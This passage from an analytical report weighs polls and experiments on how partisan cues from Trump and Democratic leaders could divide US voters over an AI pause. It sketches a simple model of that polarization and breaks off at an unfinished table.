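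The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled development of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, according to the institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025). The institute's summary, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI without proof of safety. That figure combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with the 34% who would accept it once developers had confirmed that they could control it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

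Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's bill. In the poll, 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and third-party voters, and 63% of Republicans supported a temporary pause on advanced AI combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams reported the results in September 2026, just after the bill was announced.

That gap of 9 points has a margin of error of at least 6 points if about 450 people in each party answered. The question also combined the pause with the ban on superintelligence, and some people may have supported one more than the other.

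An asterisk in the table marks an advocacy group or a progressive pollster. One row comes from a later YouGov (2026) survey of 1,559 adults, taken on July 25–27.

| Question | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 49% | 28% | 21 |
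| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July 2026 | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AI should be more regulated | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Bill requiring safety tests | AI Policy Institute*, June 2026 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| No AI smarter than humans until controllable | AI Policy Institute*, June 2026 | 84% | 83% | 1 |
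| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, against no regulation | AI Policy Institute*, June 2026 | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| The same ban, against mandatory safety measures | AI Policy Institute*, June 2026 | 26% | 18% | 8 |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress*, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | 72% | 63% | 9 |

The parties differed by 8 to 17 points on the three questions about a pause or a ban. A gap of about 10 points is a reasonable baseline, with a bit over 60% of Republicans and a bit over 70% of Democrats in favor when the question includes no milder option. But all three questions come from organizations that take a side in the debate, and their wording probably raised support in both parties. These organizations also have a reason to ask questions on which the parties agree, because bipartisan support helps them promote a bill, so the true gap may be somewhat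 larger.

### China, jobs and Trump

Mentioning competition with China doesn't by itself seem to divide the parties. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 75% of each party preferred a careful, controlled approach to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China. Majorities of both parties chose caution, with more support among Democrats than Republicans.

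The parties disagree more about working with other countries. In the May Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported the standards, compared with 72% in each party who supported domestic tests. A pause that depended on an international agreement could therefore start with less Republican support than the 63% in the Data for Progress poll.

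Naming Trump may remove much of that resistance. In May 2026, 77% of 750 Republican voters said they would support Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, according to *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI is an advocacy group, and its question differed from the others in more than its mention of Trump. Still, the result differs greatly from the finding that six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone, and in Barber and Pope's experiments, Republicans followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position.

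Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to side with Trump, who had pushed for Washington to block states from passing their own AI laws. In the spring YouGov survey, 43% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats supported the idea, a gap of −22 points. The gap nearly disappeared when the AI Policy Institute offered respondents a compromise in which states could regulate AI until Congress acted. About half of each party chose it, and only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats wanted to bar states from regulating AI altogether.

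In three surveys, Democrats were 16 or 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to hurt employment. YouGov found that 72% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Quinnipiac's figures were 78% and 61%, and in the Annenberg panel, 66% and 50% expected AI to be bad for employment. The gap seems to reflect views of the economy more than worries about people's own jobs. Among employed people in the Quinnipiac poll, 24% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. In the Annenberg panel, however, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their own job or working hours.

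An argument for a pause based on job losses would therefore appeal more to Democrats, while one based on losing control of AI would start with almost equal agreement from both parties. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, the only area where Democrats expecting harm outnumbered Republicans by a wider margin than on jobs.

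### Beliefs about AI and the economy

Sophie Borwein and four colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about these economic beliefs. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (*Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026), they argue that AI's political future depends on who people expect to gain or lose from it, and that these expectations already match people's politics to some degree.

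The survey asked about consumer prices, product quality and jobs, and about whether AI would help workers or replace them (Dolan, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, 2026). The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who give similar patterns of answers. Magistro, one of the researchers, names the four groups in *Mapping the Mindsets* (2026). Complementers expect AI to make workers more capable, substituters expect it to replace them, skeptics doubt it will have the promised effects, and uncertains don't know.

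These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted and how they voted. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay job losses over policies that would help workers adapt, such as retraining. An AI pause could delay job losses, so this group would be likely to support one.

The study is weaker evidence about the parties in 2026. YouGov ran the survey in November 2023, when Pew still found Republicans more worried about AI than Democrats. Substituters were also more likely than others to support immigration restrictions, which Republicans usually favor, as well as automation taxes and heavy regulation of AI, which Democrats usually favor. Either party could therefore have campaigned on fear of replacement. The researchers plausibly conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions, but that doesn't show which party would end up opposing AI.

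It is also a single survey, so it can't show whether these beliefs shaped people's votes or the reverse. Magistro and two colleagues have since received a grant to track such beliefs over two years, which could help answer that question.

### How firm these opinions are

Many people had no opinion on the more specific questions. In Verasight's poll, 17% of respondents weren't sure about an AI pause. By that measure, a pause looks much more like government services than abortion in Levendusky's data, which suggests that many people could still move toward their party on it.

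The share of people who say they aren't sure depends partly on how easy a pollster makes it to say so. In the spring Annenberg survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little or too much, while 13% had no opinion on a very similar Quinnipiac question. In the same Annenberg survey, 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. In February 2026, 16% weren't sure whether AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

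In the Quinnipiac poll, 63% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for factual questions, and people can know about AI without knowing where the parties stand on it. Still, 56% of Republicans didn't know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, compared with 42% of Democrats, so more Republicans may have been open to following Trump's lead.

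The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured the steadiness of opinion directly by comparing the same people's answers four months apart. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centers, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. People were far from answering at random, but many did shift. The 0.64 figure leaves out about an eighth of the panel, probably because those people were unsure at least once, so it slightly overstates how steady opinion was.

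Pollsters had hardly measured how much people cared about a pause. About three-quarters of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue, but that prediction doesn't show that AI mattered to their own vote. Verasight's results give a rough idea of how strongly people felt, since a little over half of the 67% who favored a pause favored it strongly.

In AI Policy Institute polling, 83% of Republicans wanted no AI smarter than humans until companies could control it, but only 18% preferred a temporary ban to mandatory safety measures. So Trump might be able to turn many Republicans against a pause by persuading them that safety rules would be enough, without persuading them that AI is safe.

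## The 2026 split over AI and what opinion did next

In polls before September 2026, Democrats and Republicans differed by only about 10 points on pausing AI. That month the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. If many Republicans take their views on AI from him, polls from the following weeks should show some drop in Republican support for a pause. It is less clear how Democratic voters would respond, because elected Democrats were far from united behind a pause.

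### How a new issue becomes partisan

For several years, AI was not an obvious partisan issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff trace how this began to change in state legislatures. They studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022, and surveyed 129 state legislators. In their account, a new issue can become partisan because of how politicians define the problem, which policy they propose, who joins the debate, or which older policy area they attach the issue to.

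A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that no such bias existed. The bill's Republican sponsor then objected to the software's secrecy instead, since nobody outside the companies could see how much weight it gave to each fact. The legislature dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept a requirement to open it to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado two years later, a debate about insurers' use of AI stayed on racial discrimination and ended in a party-line vote.

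The choice of policy mattered too. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. A 2021 amendment required some of those employers to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, though it carried no penalties. Among the legislators in the survey, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to softer kinds of oversight. Only about 2% of those invited took part, including about 43 Democrats, so the margin of error on that 29-point gap is roughly 17 points.

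The closest measure to an AI pause in the study is a 2022 Colorado law that temporarily stopped police and public schools from acquiring facial recognition systems. Although the law was forceful, some Republicans voted for it, including some who had fought the insurance bill a year earlier. Six academics testified for the law. None had testified on the insurance bill, whose witnesses were mostly insurance associations on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other.

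By these standards, an AI pause might or might not become a partisan issue. Losing control of AI is a new danger that neither party has adopted as its issue. But job losses and environmental harm already worry Democrats more than Republicans, a pause is a much stronger measure than a notice to job applicants, and Sanders and Casar's version depends on a new federal regulator. Republican legislators in the survey were about 31 points less supportive than Democratic ones of building up the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

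Jacobson and her colleagues studied only bills that became law, so they could have missed the most partisan fights, which may have kept bills from passing. Their evidence also comes from politicians, and from a time when few voters had used a chatbot. It explains how a party's leaders might come to take a side, which has to happen before voters can follow them.

### Where the leaders stood

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The vote showed that Republicans in Congress would break with the AI industry when states' powers were at stake, but not what they thought about slowing AI down. A conservative who wanted to protect states' rights and a liberal who wanted strict regulation could both vote to remove the moratorium, and once it was sure to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it. Ted Cruz, the Republican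 senator who had championed it, also voted to remove it.

That question came up more directly in September 2026. On September 12, the New York Times reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slowdown. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) describes many AI leaders making similar calls around that time. They wanted to give government regulation time to catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

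By September 18, Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", told people not to kill "the Golden Goose", and argued that regulation would put American AI at a disadvantage to China, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). He then held a summit with technology companies, where he said they should "self-regulate" and signed an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence".

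Some Republican candidates took a different position in the middle of their campaigns. Mike Rogers, the party's nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development so that the government and its partners could catch up, and called for a "national security framework". Jacobson and her colleagues would call this subsystem shopping, an attempt to attach AI to a policy area where Republicans are comfortable. Ken Paxton, the nominee in Texas, campaigned for limits on how chatbots deal with children but took no position on the dangers AI companies were warning about.

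Rogers's Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, used Trump's statements against Rogers, predicting that he would do whatever Trump wanted. Michigan Republicans could also learn from such an attack where Trump stands, which might help divide opinion by party, though El-Sayed presumably didn't intend that.

Democrats were less sharply divided. Sanders and Casar proposed a pause, while most elected Democrats asked for regulation. James Talarico, Paxton's opponent in Texas, was fairly typical of the second group. His platform focused on preventing job losses and tightening export controls on AI chips, and he spoke of comprehensive federal guardrails. A Democratic voter who listened to Talarico would learn that the party wanted rules for AI, and might reasonably conclude that the party did not want to stop AI.

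So the two leaderships had not taken firm opposite sides on a pause. Trump had taken a firm side, but some Republican candidates had not followed him, and only a few prominent Democrats had gone as far as supporting a pause. This split was much smaller than the Danish ones over welfare, where the governing parties were united and the opposition attacked them at once. Republican dissent may not matter much, since in Agadjanian's experiment and the dispute over Syria, Republicans followed Trump whatever others in the party said. The lack of a strong Democratic cue probably matters more, because without one the polls can test only half of what a full split would do.

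Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November election. That gives them more ways to keep AI in the news, but the result is weak evidence of what voters think of a pause. In early October, 21% of voters put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, up from 7% the previous December, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By comparison, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

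### Polls from before and after Trump's statements

Several polls published in September came too early to measure a response to Trump's "hoax" remark. The warnings he was answering had been in the news since about September 12, and ABC News had reported the remark by September 18, so he probably made it between those dates. Marquette University's poll, in which about two-thirds of adults called AI a bad thing for society, took place earlier in the month. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published on September 16, reports a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Most of the interviews for that poll must have taken place before Trump's remark could have affected opinion.

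A CBS poll published on September 18 is more relevant to a pause. Most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and they wanted to slow its development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A pause as defined here can mean slowing or stopping, so a politician who opposes "stopping AI" and one who supports "slowing it down" could both claim public support.

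Three polls clearly came afterwards. YouGov interviewed people on September 18–21, AP-NORC on September 24–28 and Navigator, a progressive polling project, on October 1–5. The table pairs each poll with the closest earlier question.

| Question | Earlier poll | Democrats | Republicans | Later poll | Democrats | Republicans | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, July 2026 | 68% | 56% | Labow, late September | 76% | 54% | +10 |
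| Very concerned about AI, or its risks are very serious | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 49% | 28% | YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) | 53% | 29% | +3 |
| AI needs more regulation | Navigator, December 2025 | 63% | 59% | Navigator Research, October | 74% | 61% | +9 |

The party gap is wider in every row, but Republicans' answers hardly differ between the two polls. They are 2 points lower on the first question, 1 point higher on the second and 2 points higher on the third. Nearly all of the widening comes from Democrats, who are 4 to 11 points higher. If Trump had persuaded many Republicans to stop worrying about AI, the change should have been among Republicans.

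None of these changes is securely established. For the late September poll, AP-NORC (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats, so the 22-point gap is accurate to within about 6 points. The gap in YouGov's July poll is less precise, and the margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is about 10 points, as large as the difference itself. The pollsters also worded their questions differently. In the second row, a person can think AI's risks are very serious without being very concerned about them.

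The third row is the best comparison because the same organization asked about more regulation in both polls. If each poll sampled about 430 people in each party, the 9-point growth in the gap has a margin of error of about 9 points before adjusting for weighting. The 11-point rise among Democrats is more certain, with a margin of about 6. But the polls were ten months apart, so most of the change could have come long before September.

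There is a little evidence that it came late. In July, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). That 5-point gap is close to the one Navigator found in December and much smaller than the one it found in October. However, the surveys used different samples, and Rutgers asked about "strict" regulation while Navigator asked about "more" regulation.

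#### Why Democrats might have moved

Democrats could have been reacting against Trump, much as voters in Nicholson's experiments turned against policies that the other side's leader endorsed. A prominent statement from Trump that AI needs no regulation might turn Democrats against that position, even if their own leaders had not agreed on an alternative.

They could also have been responding to the warnings themselves. In that case, Republicans and independents should have moved as well, unless something held them back. Trump's statements may have done that for Republicans, by lowering their support for regulation about as much as the warnings raised it. Something similar may have happened with mail voting in the spring of 2020, when support rose in both parties but less among Republicans.

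The change among independents makes this second explanation less convincing. Their support for more regulation rose 4 points, from 52% in December to 56% in October, which is much closer to the Republicans' 2-point rise than to the Democrats' 11. Trump reduced Republican support for more regulation by about 2 points if Republicans would otherwise have moved like independents, and by about 9 if they would have moved like Democrats. Independents are the smallest group in the poll and their figure is the least reliable, but it suggests that Democrats were the ones behaving unusually.

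These polls could have missed a real effect on Republicans. In Tappin and Hewitt's experiment, a pair of opposing cues from Trump and Obama had an effect of about 5 points after three days. An effect of that size on the share of Republicans who think AI is moving too fast would be barely larger than AP-NORC's margin of error for Republicans. The polls are better at ruling out a shift like the Danish reversals, in which 17 points of a party's voters changed sides within weeks. If Republicans had moved that far, it is unlikely that 54% of them would still have said AI was developing too fast.

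### The rise and fall in Republicans' opinion of AI

One set of polls does look like Republicans following Trump. Navigator has asked registered voters three times whether they view AI favorably or unfavorably. Among Republicans, net favorability (the favorable share minus the unfavorable share) was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in early October. The drop is consistent with AI companies' warnings alarming the public, and the rebound with Trump then reassuring Republican voters.

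The dates allow this. Boudreau (2026) published the September results in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* on September 17, and the results file is dated September 14. Navigator's October file is dated the last day of interviewing, so the September interviews probably ended on the 14th, around or just before Trump's first statements. The October interviews took place at least two weeks after those statements and after his summit.

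Net favorability makes changes in opinion look large because a person who switches from an unfavorable to a favorable view counts twice. Between September and October, the share of Republicans with a favorable view rose from 47% to 54%, and the share with an unfavorable view fell from 48% to 39%. The 16-point rise in net favorability could have happened with no more than about one Republican in eleven changing sides outright and a few others moving in or out of having no opinion.

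The margin of error for net favorability in a group of *n* people is 1.96 × √((*F* + *U* − (*F* − *U*)²)/*n*), where *F* and *U* are the favorable and unfavorable shares. Russell, Smith and Cousens's *Views of AI and data centers* (2025) reports a main sample of 1,000 registered voters for the December poll, and Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 05.07.2026* (2026) reports the same for an April poll. If the same was true in the fall and 43% of each sample were Republicans or leaned Republican, as in Pew's national figures, each poll had about 430 Republicans. The margin of error is then about 9 points for their net favorability and about 13 points for a change between two polls.

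A rise of 16 points passes that test. But if the design effect were as large as in the Annenberg survey, the margin would be about 17 points and the rise would fall just short. The usual formula is also only a rough guide here, because Navigator recruits from an opt-in online panel.

The September figure of −1 for Republicans may also have been low by chance. In the same poll, people who had voted for Trump in 2024, a group that overlaps heavily with Republicans, came out at +6, with 50% favorable and 44% unfavorable. If the true figure for Republicans was nearer to +6, more than a third of the apparent recovery in October came from that low reading rather than from a change in opinion.

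#### Whether everyone else moved too

If Trump caused the October rise, Republicans should have moved more than other voters. In Navigator's polling, net favorability among all voters went from +8 to −9 and then to +1. If 43% of those voters were Republicans, subtracting their contribution from each change gives an estimate of how much everyone else moved.

| Group | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
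|---|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | +8 | −9 | +1 |
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Everyone else (calculated) | about +1 | about −15 | about −10 |
| Men aged 55 and over | +10 | −10 | +12 |

Democrats and independents together also seem to have become more favorable to AI between September and October, by about 5 points. Trust in Trump can't explain their shift. Something else apparently raised opinion of AI a little across the electorate, perhaps the fading of September's alarming news, or else the September sample happened to include unusually many people with negative views of AI.

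Subtracting that 5 points leaves about 11 points specific to Republicans. This is the best estimate of Trump's effect from these data, but its margin of error is about 17 points with simple random samples and about 22 with the larger design effect. The estimate is therefore consistent with either a strong cue from Trump or none at all.

By October, however, Republicans had regained almost everything they had lost since December, while other voters had regained only about a third. If bad news had merely come and gone, both groups should have recovered to a similar extent. Zaller's model would predict this difference if a party cue had given Republicans, but not other voters, a reason to dismiss the news. But the difference is also smaller than its margin of error.

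Most Americans also said they had heard little or nothing about Trump's summit and his order renaming AI (59% in October). His earlier remarks may have reached more people, since 83% were hearing at least some news about AI. If attentive Republicans had warmed to AI and inattentive ones had not, that would be much stronger evidence of cue-taking than the overall Republican figure.

Voters knew even less about the people on the other side of the dispute: 83% were unfamiliar with Amodei, and 65% with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republican legislators in the state survey were readier than Democrats to listen to private companies, so Republican voters might also be receptive if AI companies requested a slowdown. But the request could have less influence if those voters don't know the people making it.

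### Liking AI and opposing a pause

Even if Trump improved Republicans' opinion of AI, that would not necessarily have turned them against slowing it down. In the October poll, 57% of people who said they loved AI wanted more regulation of it, as did 62% of frequent users.

In October, 54% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI and 61% wanted more regulation of it, so at least 15% held both views, and the real share was probably much larger. Both figures were about the same as they had been in December (55% and 59%), though Republicans' feelings about AI may have changed in between.

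Supporting regulation is also different from supporting a pause, and the October poll doesn't show how many people want a pause. The belief that AI is developing too fast is closer to support for a pause, and a bare majority of Republicans still held it after Trump's statements. Few people in either party think development is too slow (8% of all adults). But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want tests or more care from companies, or may simply regret the way things are going. A 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico told Ortutay and Sanders that she feared AI would be overused and make people lazy, and that its speed didn't really bother her.

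In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the same about growing the economy and competing with countries like China. Trump's case against a slowdown rests on China, so it could work on Republicans without persuading them that AI is safe. Calling the danger a hoax may be the weaker half of his message, because so many Republicans want AI kept under control.

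None of these polls has results by party for the same question about a pause from both before and after mid-September. Data for Progress published a result that month showing 63% support among Republicans, but there is no comparable result from October. The evidence on a pause itself is therefore indirect, and it all comes from the first few weeks.

### Data centers

Trump had longer to shift Republican opinion on data centers, and he seems to have failed. He has defended building data centers as good for the economy and national security. In August 2026, he wrote that communities opposing them "want to be backwards and poor".

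Opinion was still unsettled in December 2025, when Navigator found that 36% would support a data center in their local community, 32% would oppose it and 32% were unsure. Republicans supported one by a margin of 15 points, and Democrats opposed one by 5. Most people had heard little or nothing about the subject. Research on party cues suggests that a party leader should have the most influence in these conditions.

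By September, 58% of voters were opposed, including 63% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 53% of Republicans. The share who were strongly opposed had risen from 17% to 36%. Half of "MAGA Republicans", the people who identify most closely with Trump's movement, had an unfavorable view of data centers.

If about 32% of each party was unsure in December, as in the whole sample, roughly 27% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats were opposed. Opposition would then have risen by about 26 points in both parties over nine months, and the gap between them would have stayed at about 10 points. The Annenberg panel's summer survey had already found 54% of Republicans opposed, so Trump's August post does not seem to have reduced opposition in the following weeks either.

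This is the clearest case in this research of Republicans moving in large numbers against a position that Trump was promoting. It resembles the Norwegian debate over begging, in which voters of every party responded to the same arguments. Trump may have slowed the shift, and nobody can know how many Republicans would have turned against data centers if he had stayed silent. But if he did slow it, it is odd that Democrats, who had no reason to follow him, moved no further than Republicans.

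Other Republicans also made it easier for their voters to disagree with Trump. Rogers called for a one-year moratorium on new data centers in Michigan, and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centers pay for the utilities they use. But dissent of this kind did little to weaken Trump's influence in the earlier experiments, so the nature of the issue is probably a better explanation. Voters worried most that data centers would use too much energy and raise utility bills (44%), which people can check without help from a politician. The next most common worry was the use of scarce water (38%).

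Voters can check much less for themselves about an AI pause than about a local data center. Most will never see an AI system escape human control, or see China overtake the United States because of a pause, so they would have to take somebody's word for both. The dispute over data centers shows that Trump's influence on AI policy has limits, but Republicans may well follow him more closely on a pause.

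### Which party voters trust on AI

Neither party had won the public's trust on AI by the fall of 2026, and polls disagreed about which was ahead. On September 15, Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small lead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a significant Democratic advantage. AP-NORC then found the parties almost even, with 23% trusting the Democratic Party more and 21% the Republican Party.

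In Navigator's own polls, trust on AI shifted toward the Democrats. In December 2025, 23% of voters trusted Democrats on AI and 25% trusted Republicans. By October 2026, 32% trusted Democrats and 23% trusted "Trump and Republicans". The order of these results would fit a public that disliked what Trump said in September. But naming him in the question may have lowered the Republican figure, since only 33% of voters approved of his handling of AI and 52% disapproved. AP-NORC found 31% approval and 67% disapproval. The two polls differ mostly because fewer people gave no opinion in AP-NORC's.

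The share who would not choose a party is more informative than the lead. In October, 44% trusted neither party on AI or didn't know, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. According to Ortutay and Sanders, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better able to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each party said neither was.

That could make voters slower to follow their leaders, since cue-taking depends on trust. It could equally mean that they had not yet heard enough to judge. The second explanation fits better, at least for Democrats, because in September only 13% of Americans said that Democrats in Congress were focused on AI, compared with 19% who said so of Trump and Republicans in Congress. If Democratic leaders united behind a pause, many of their voters would be learning for the first time that the party had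 a position on AI.

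## An estimate for an AI pause

The most direct test of how far leaders could divide voters over an AI pause would be to tell randomly chosen people that Trump or a leading Democrat supports or opposes one. A search turned up no such experiment on a pause or on AI regulation in general. Any estimate must therefore rely on effect sizes from other issues, though a few experiments on AI are similar enough to help.

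### The nearest experiments

The closest study is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024). In June 2024, the researchers recruited 4,451 Americans online, split about equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some participants read that Democratic candidates were using AI to deceive voters, some read the same about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked everyone whether the development and use of powerful AI systems should be stopped immediately and banned for now.

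In the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats agreed, a party gap of −11 points. Democrats who read about the deception were significantly more likely to agree, even when the text accused their own party, so the deception itself evidently mattered to them. But neither text mentioned a party's position on AI policy, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow one.

In the control group, support for a complete stop was far below the share of people who think AI is developing too fast. Republicans supported a stop more than Democrats did, which fits Pew's 2023 results, though the researchers did not try to make these samples representative.

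In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested the reverse, whether a candidate's policy positions change votes. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes blocking state AI laws. Each person considered a Democratic or a Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position, such as making AI companies liable for harm to children, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters strongly favored Republicans who would hold the companies liable, and Harris voters favored Democrats who would. This suggests that Republican candidates could gain votes by breaking with Trump on AI. However, people are poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge, and Lenz's panel surveys suggest that policy seldom changes it.

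Party labels can also change how people respond to an AI system. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. A short message saying the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. In the registered trial *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026), participants reflect on their economic or cultural identity before answering questions about AI policy. The trial includes no party cues, and its registration lists no results.

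### A simple calculation

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published forecast. Let *s* be the share of a party's voters who support a pause at the start, *r* the share who have heard their leaders' position, and *a* the share of hearers who switch after learning that their leaders disagree with them. In the party whose leaders oppose a pause, support becomes:

*s*(1 − *ra*)

In the party whose leaders favor one, it becomes:

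*s* + (1 − *s*)*ra*

If a fraction *h* of the people who haven't yet heard the cue hear it each week, then after *t* weeks:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

The starting values are the 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. The estimate assumes that a fifth of those who haven't heard the cue hear it each week (*h* = 0.2), and that a quarter of hearers who disagree with their leaders switch (*a* = 0.25). In the table, total support assumes two parties of equal size and no independents. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

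| Weeks | Have heard the cue | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76% | 54% | 22 | 65% |
| 1 | 20% | 77% | 51% | 26 | 64% |
| 4 | 59% | 80% | 46% | 34 | 63% |
| 8 | 83% | 81% | 43% | 38 | 62% |
| 12 | 93% | 82% | 41% | 40 | 62% |

Republican support for a pause falls below half during the second week. Half of the eventual change happens in just over three weeks, because the number of people who haven't heard their leaders' position shrinks quickly. The gap between the parties never exceeds 41.5 points, because three-quarters of people who disagree with their leaders keep their view even after learning the leaders' position.

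Total support falls because fewer Democrats oppose a pause at the start than Republicans support one. Among 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, 120 Democrats start out opposed and 270 Republicans start out in favor. After twelve weeks, 63 fewer Republicans and 28 more Democrats support a pause, so total support drops from 650 to 615. Under these assumptions, a split between leaders always moves total support toward 50%, so a pause that began with minority support would gain supporters.

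Combining the two formulas gives a new gap of *G* + *ra*(1 − *G*), where *G* is the starting gap as a proportion. This does not depend on the level of support, so although AP-NORC's question probably overstates support for a pause, the gap is unaffected as long as the overstatement is equal in both parties.

That may not be so. In the Politico poll that Goddard summarizes, Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping a lead over other countries, which a pause might put at risk. On the other hand, the gap was only 9 points in the Data for Progress poll (72% to 63%). Starting from that gap, the same assumptions give a gap of 22 points after four weeks and 30 after twelve, when Republican support is down to 48%.

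### How many voters hear the cue

The assumption that 93% of voters hear the cue within twelve weeks is probably the weakest part of the calculation, because in Lenz's panels the share who knew the parties' positions never rose above half.

A poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, 2026, around the time of Trump's "hoax" remark, gives a rough check. According to *Trump and AI* (2026), 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation in AI ahead of safety, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% weren't sure. Some of the 42% must have been guessing, and people could think Trump favors innovation without knowing that he opposes a slowdown. Democrats had a clearer idea of his position, with 63% saying he put innovation first.

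The 28% may include many people who assumed that Trump agreed with them, since 73% of Republicans in the poll put safety first. Such voters can want a pause without feeling disloyal to Trump. A clearer statement from him could change their opinions the most.

If no more than half of each party's voters ever learned their leaders' position, the gap would grow from 22 points to 31 after twelve weeks. Starting from the Data for Progress figures, it would grow from 9 points to 20. If the two parties' leaders firmly opposed each other on a pause for three months, a gap of 20 to 30 points is more realistic than one of 40.

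News coverage mainly affects how fast the gap between the parties grows. If only a twentieth of the voters who hadn't yet heard the cue heard it each week, the gap in the main example would be 31 points after twelve weeks and would take about a year to reach 40.

AP-NORC's figures may also include some of the effect already, because its interviews took place after Trump had come out against a slowdown. Suppose 42% of Republicans had heard his position by then, and a quarter of those who heard it and disagreed had switched to his side. Republican support would then have been about 60% before he took that position, and would fall to about 45% once everyone had heard it. If nobody had heard it before the poll, support would instead fall to 40.5%.

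### How many hearers switch

The table shows the main calculation with rates measured on other issues. The Danish rate is based on everyone who disagreed with the party at the start, including any who never heard its new position, so the rate among those who did hear it may have been higher.

| Share of dissenting hearers who switch | Where the rate comes from | Gap after 4 weeks | Gap after 12 weeks | Republican support after 12 weeks |
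|---|---|---|---|---|
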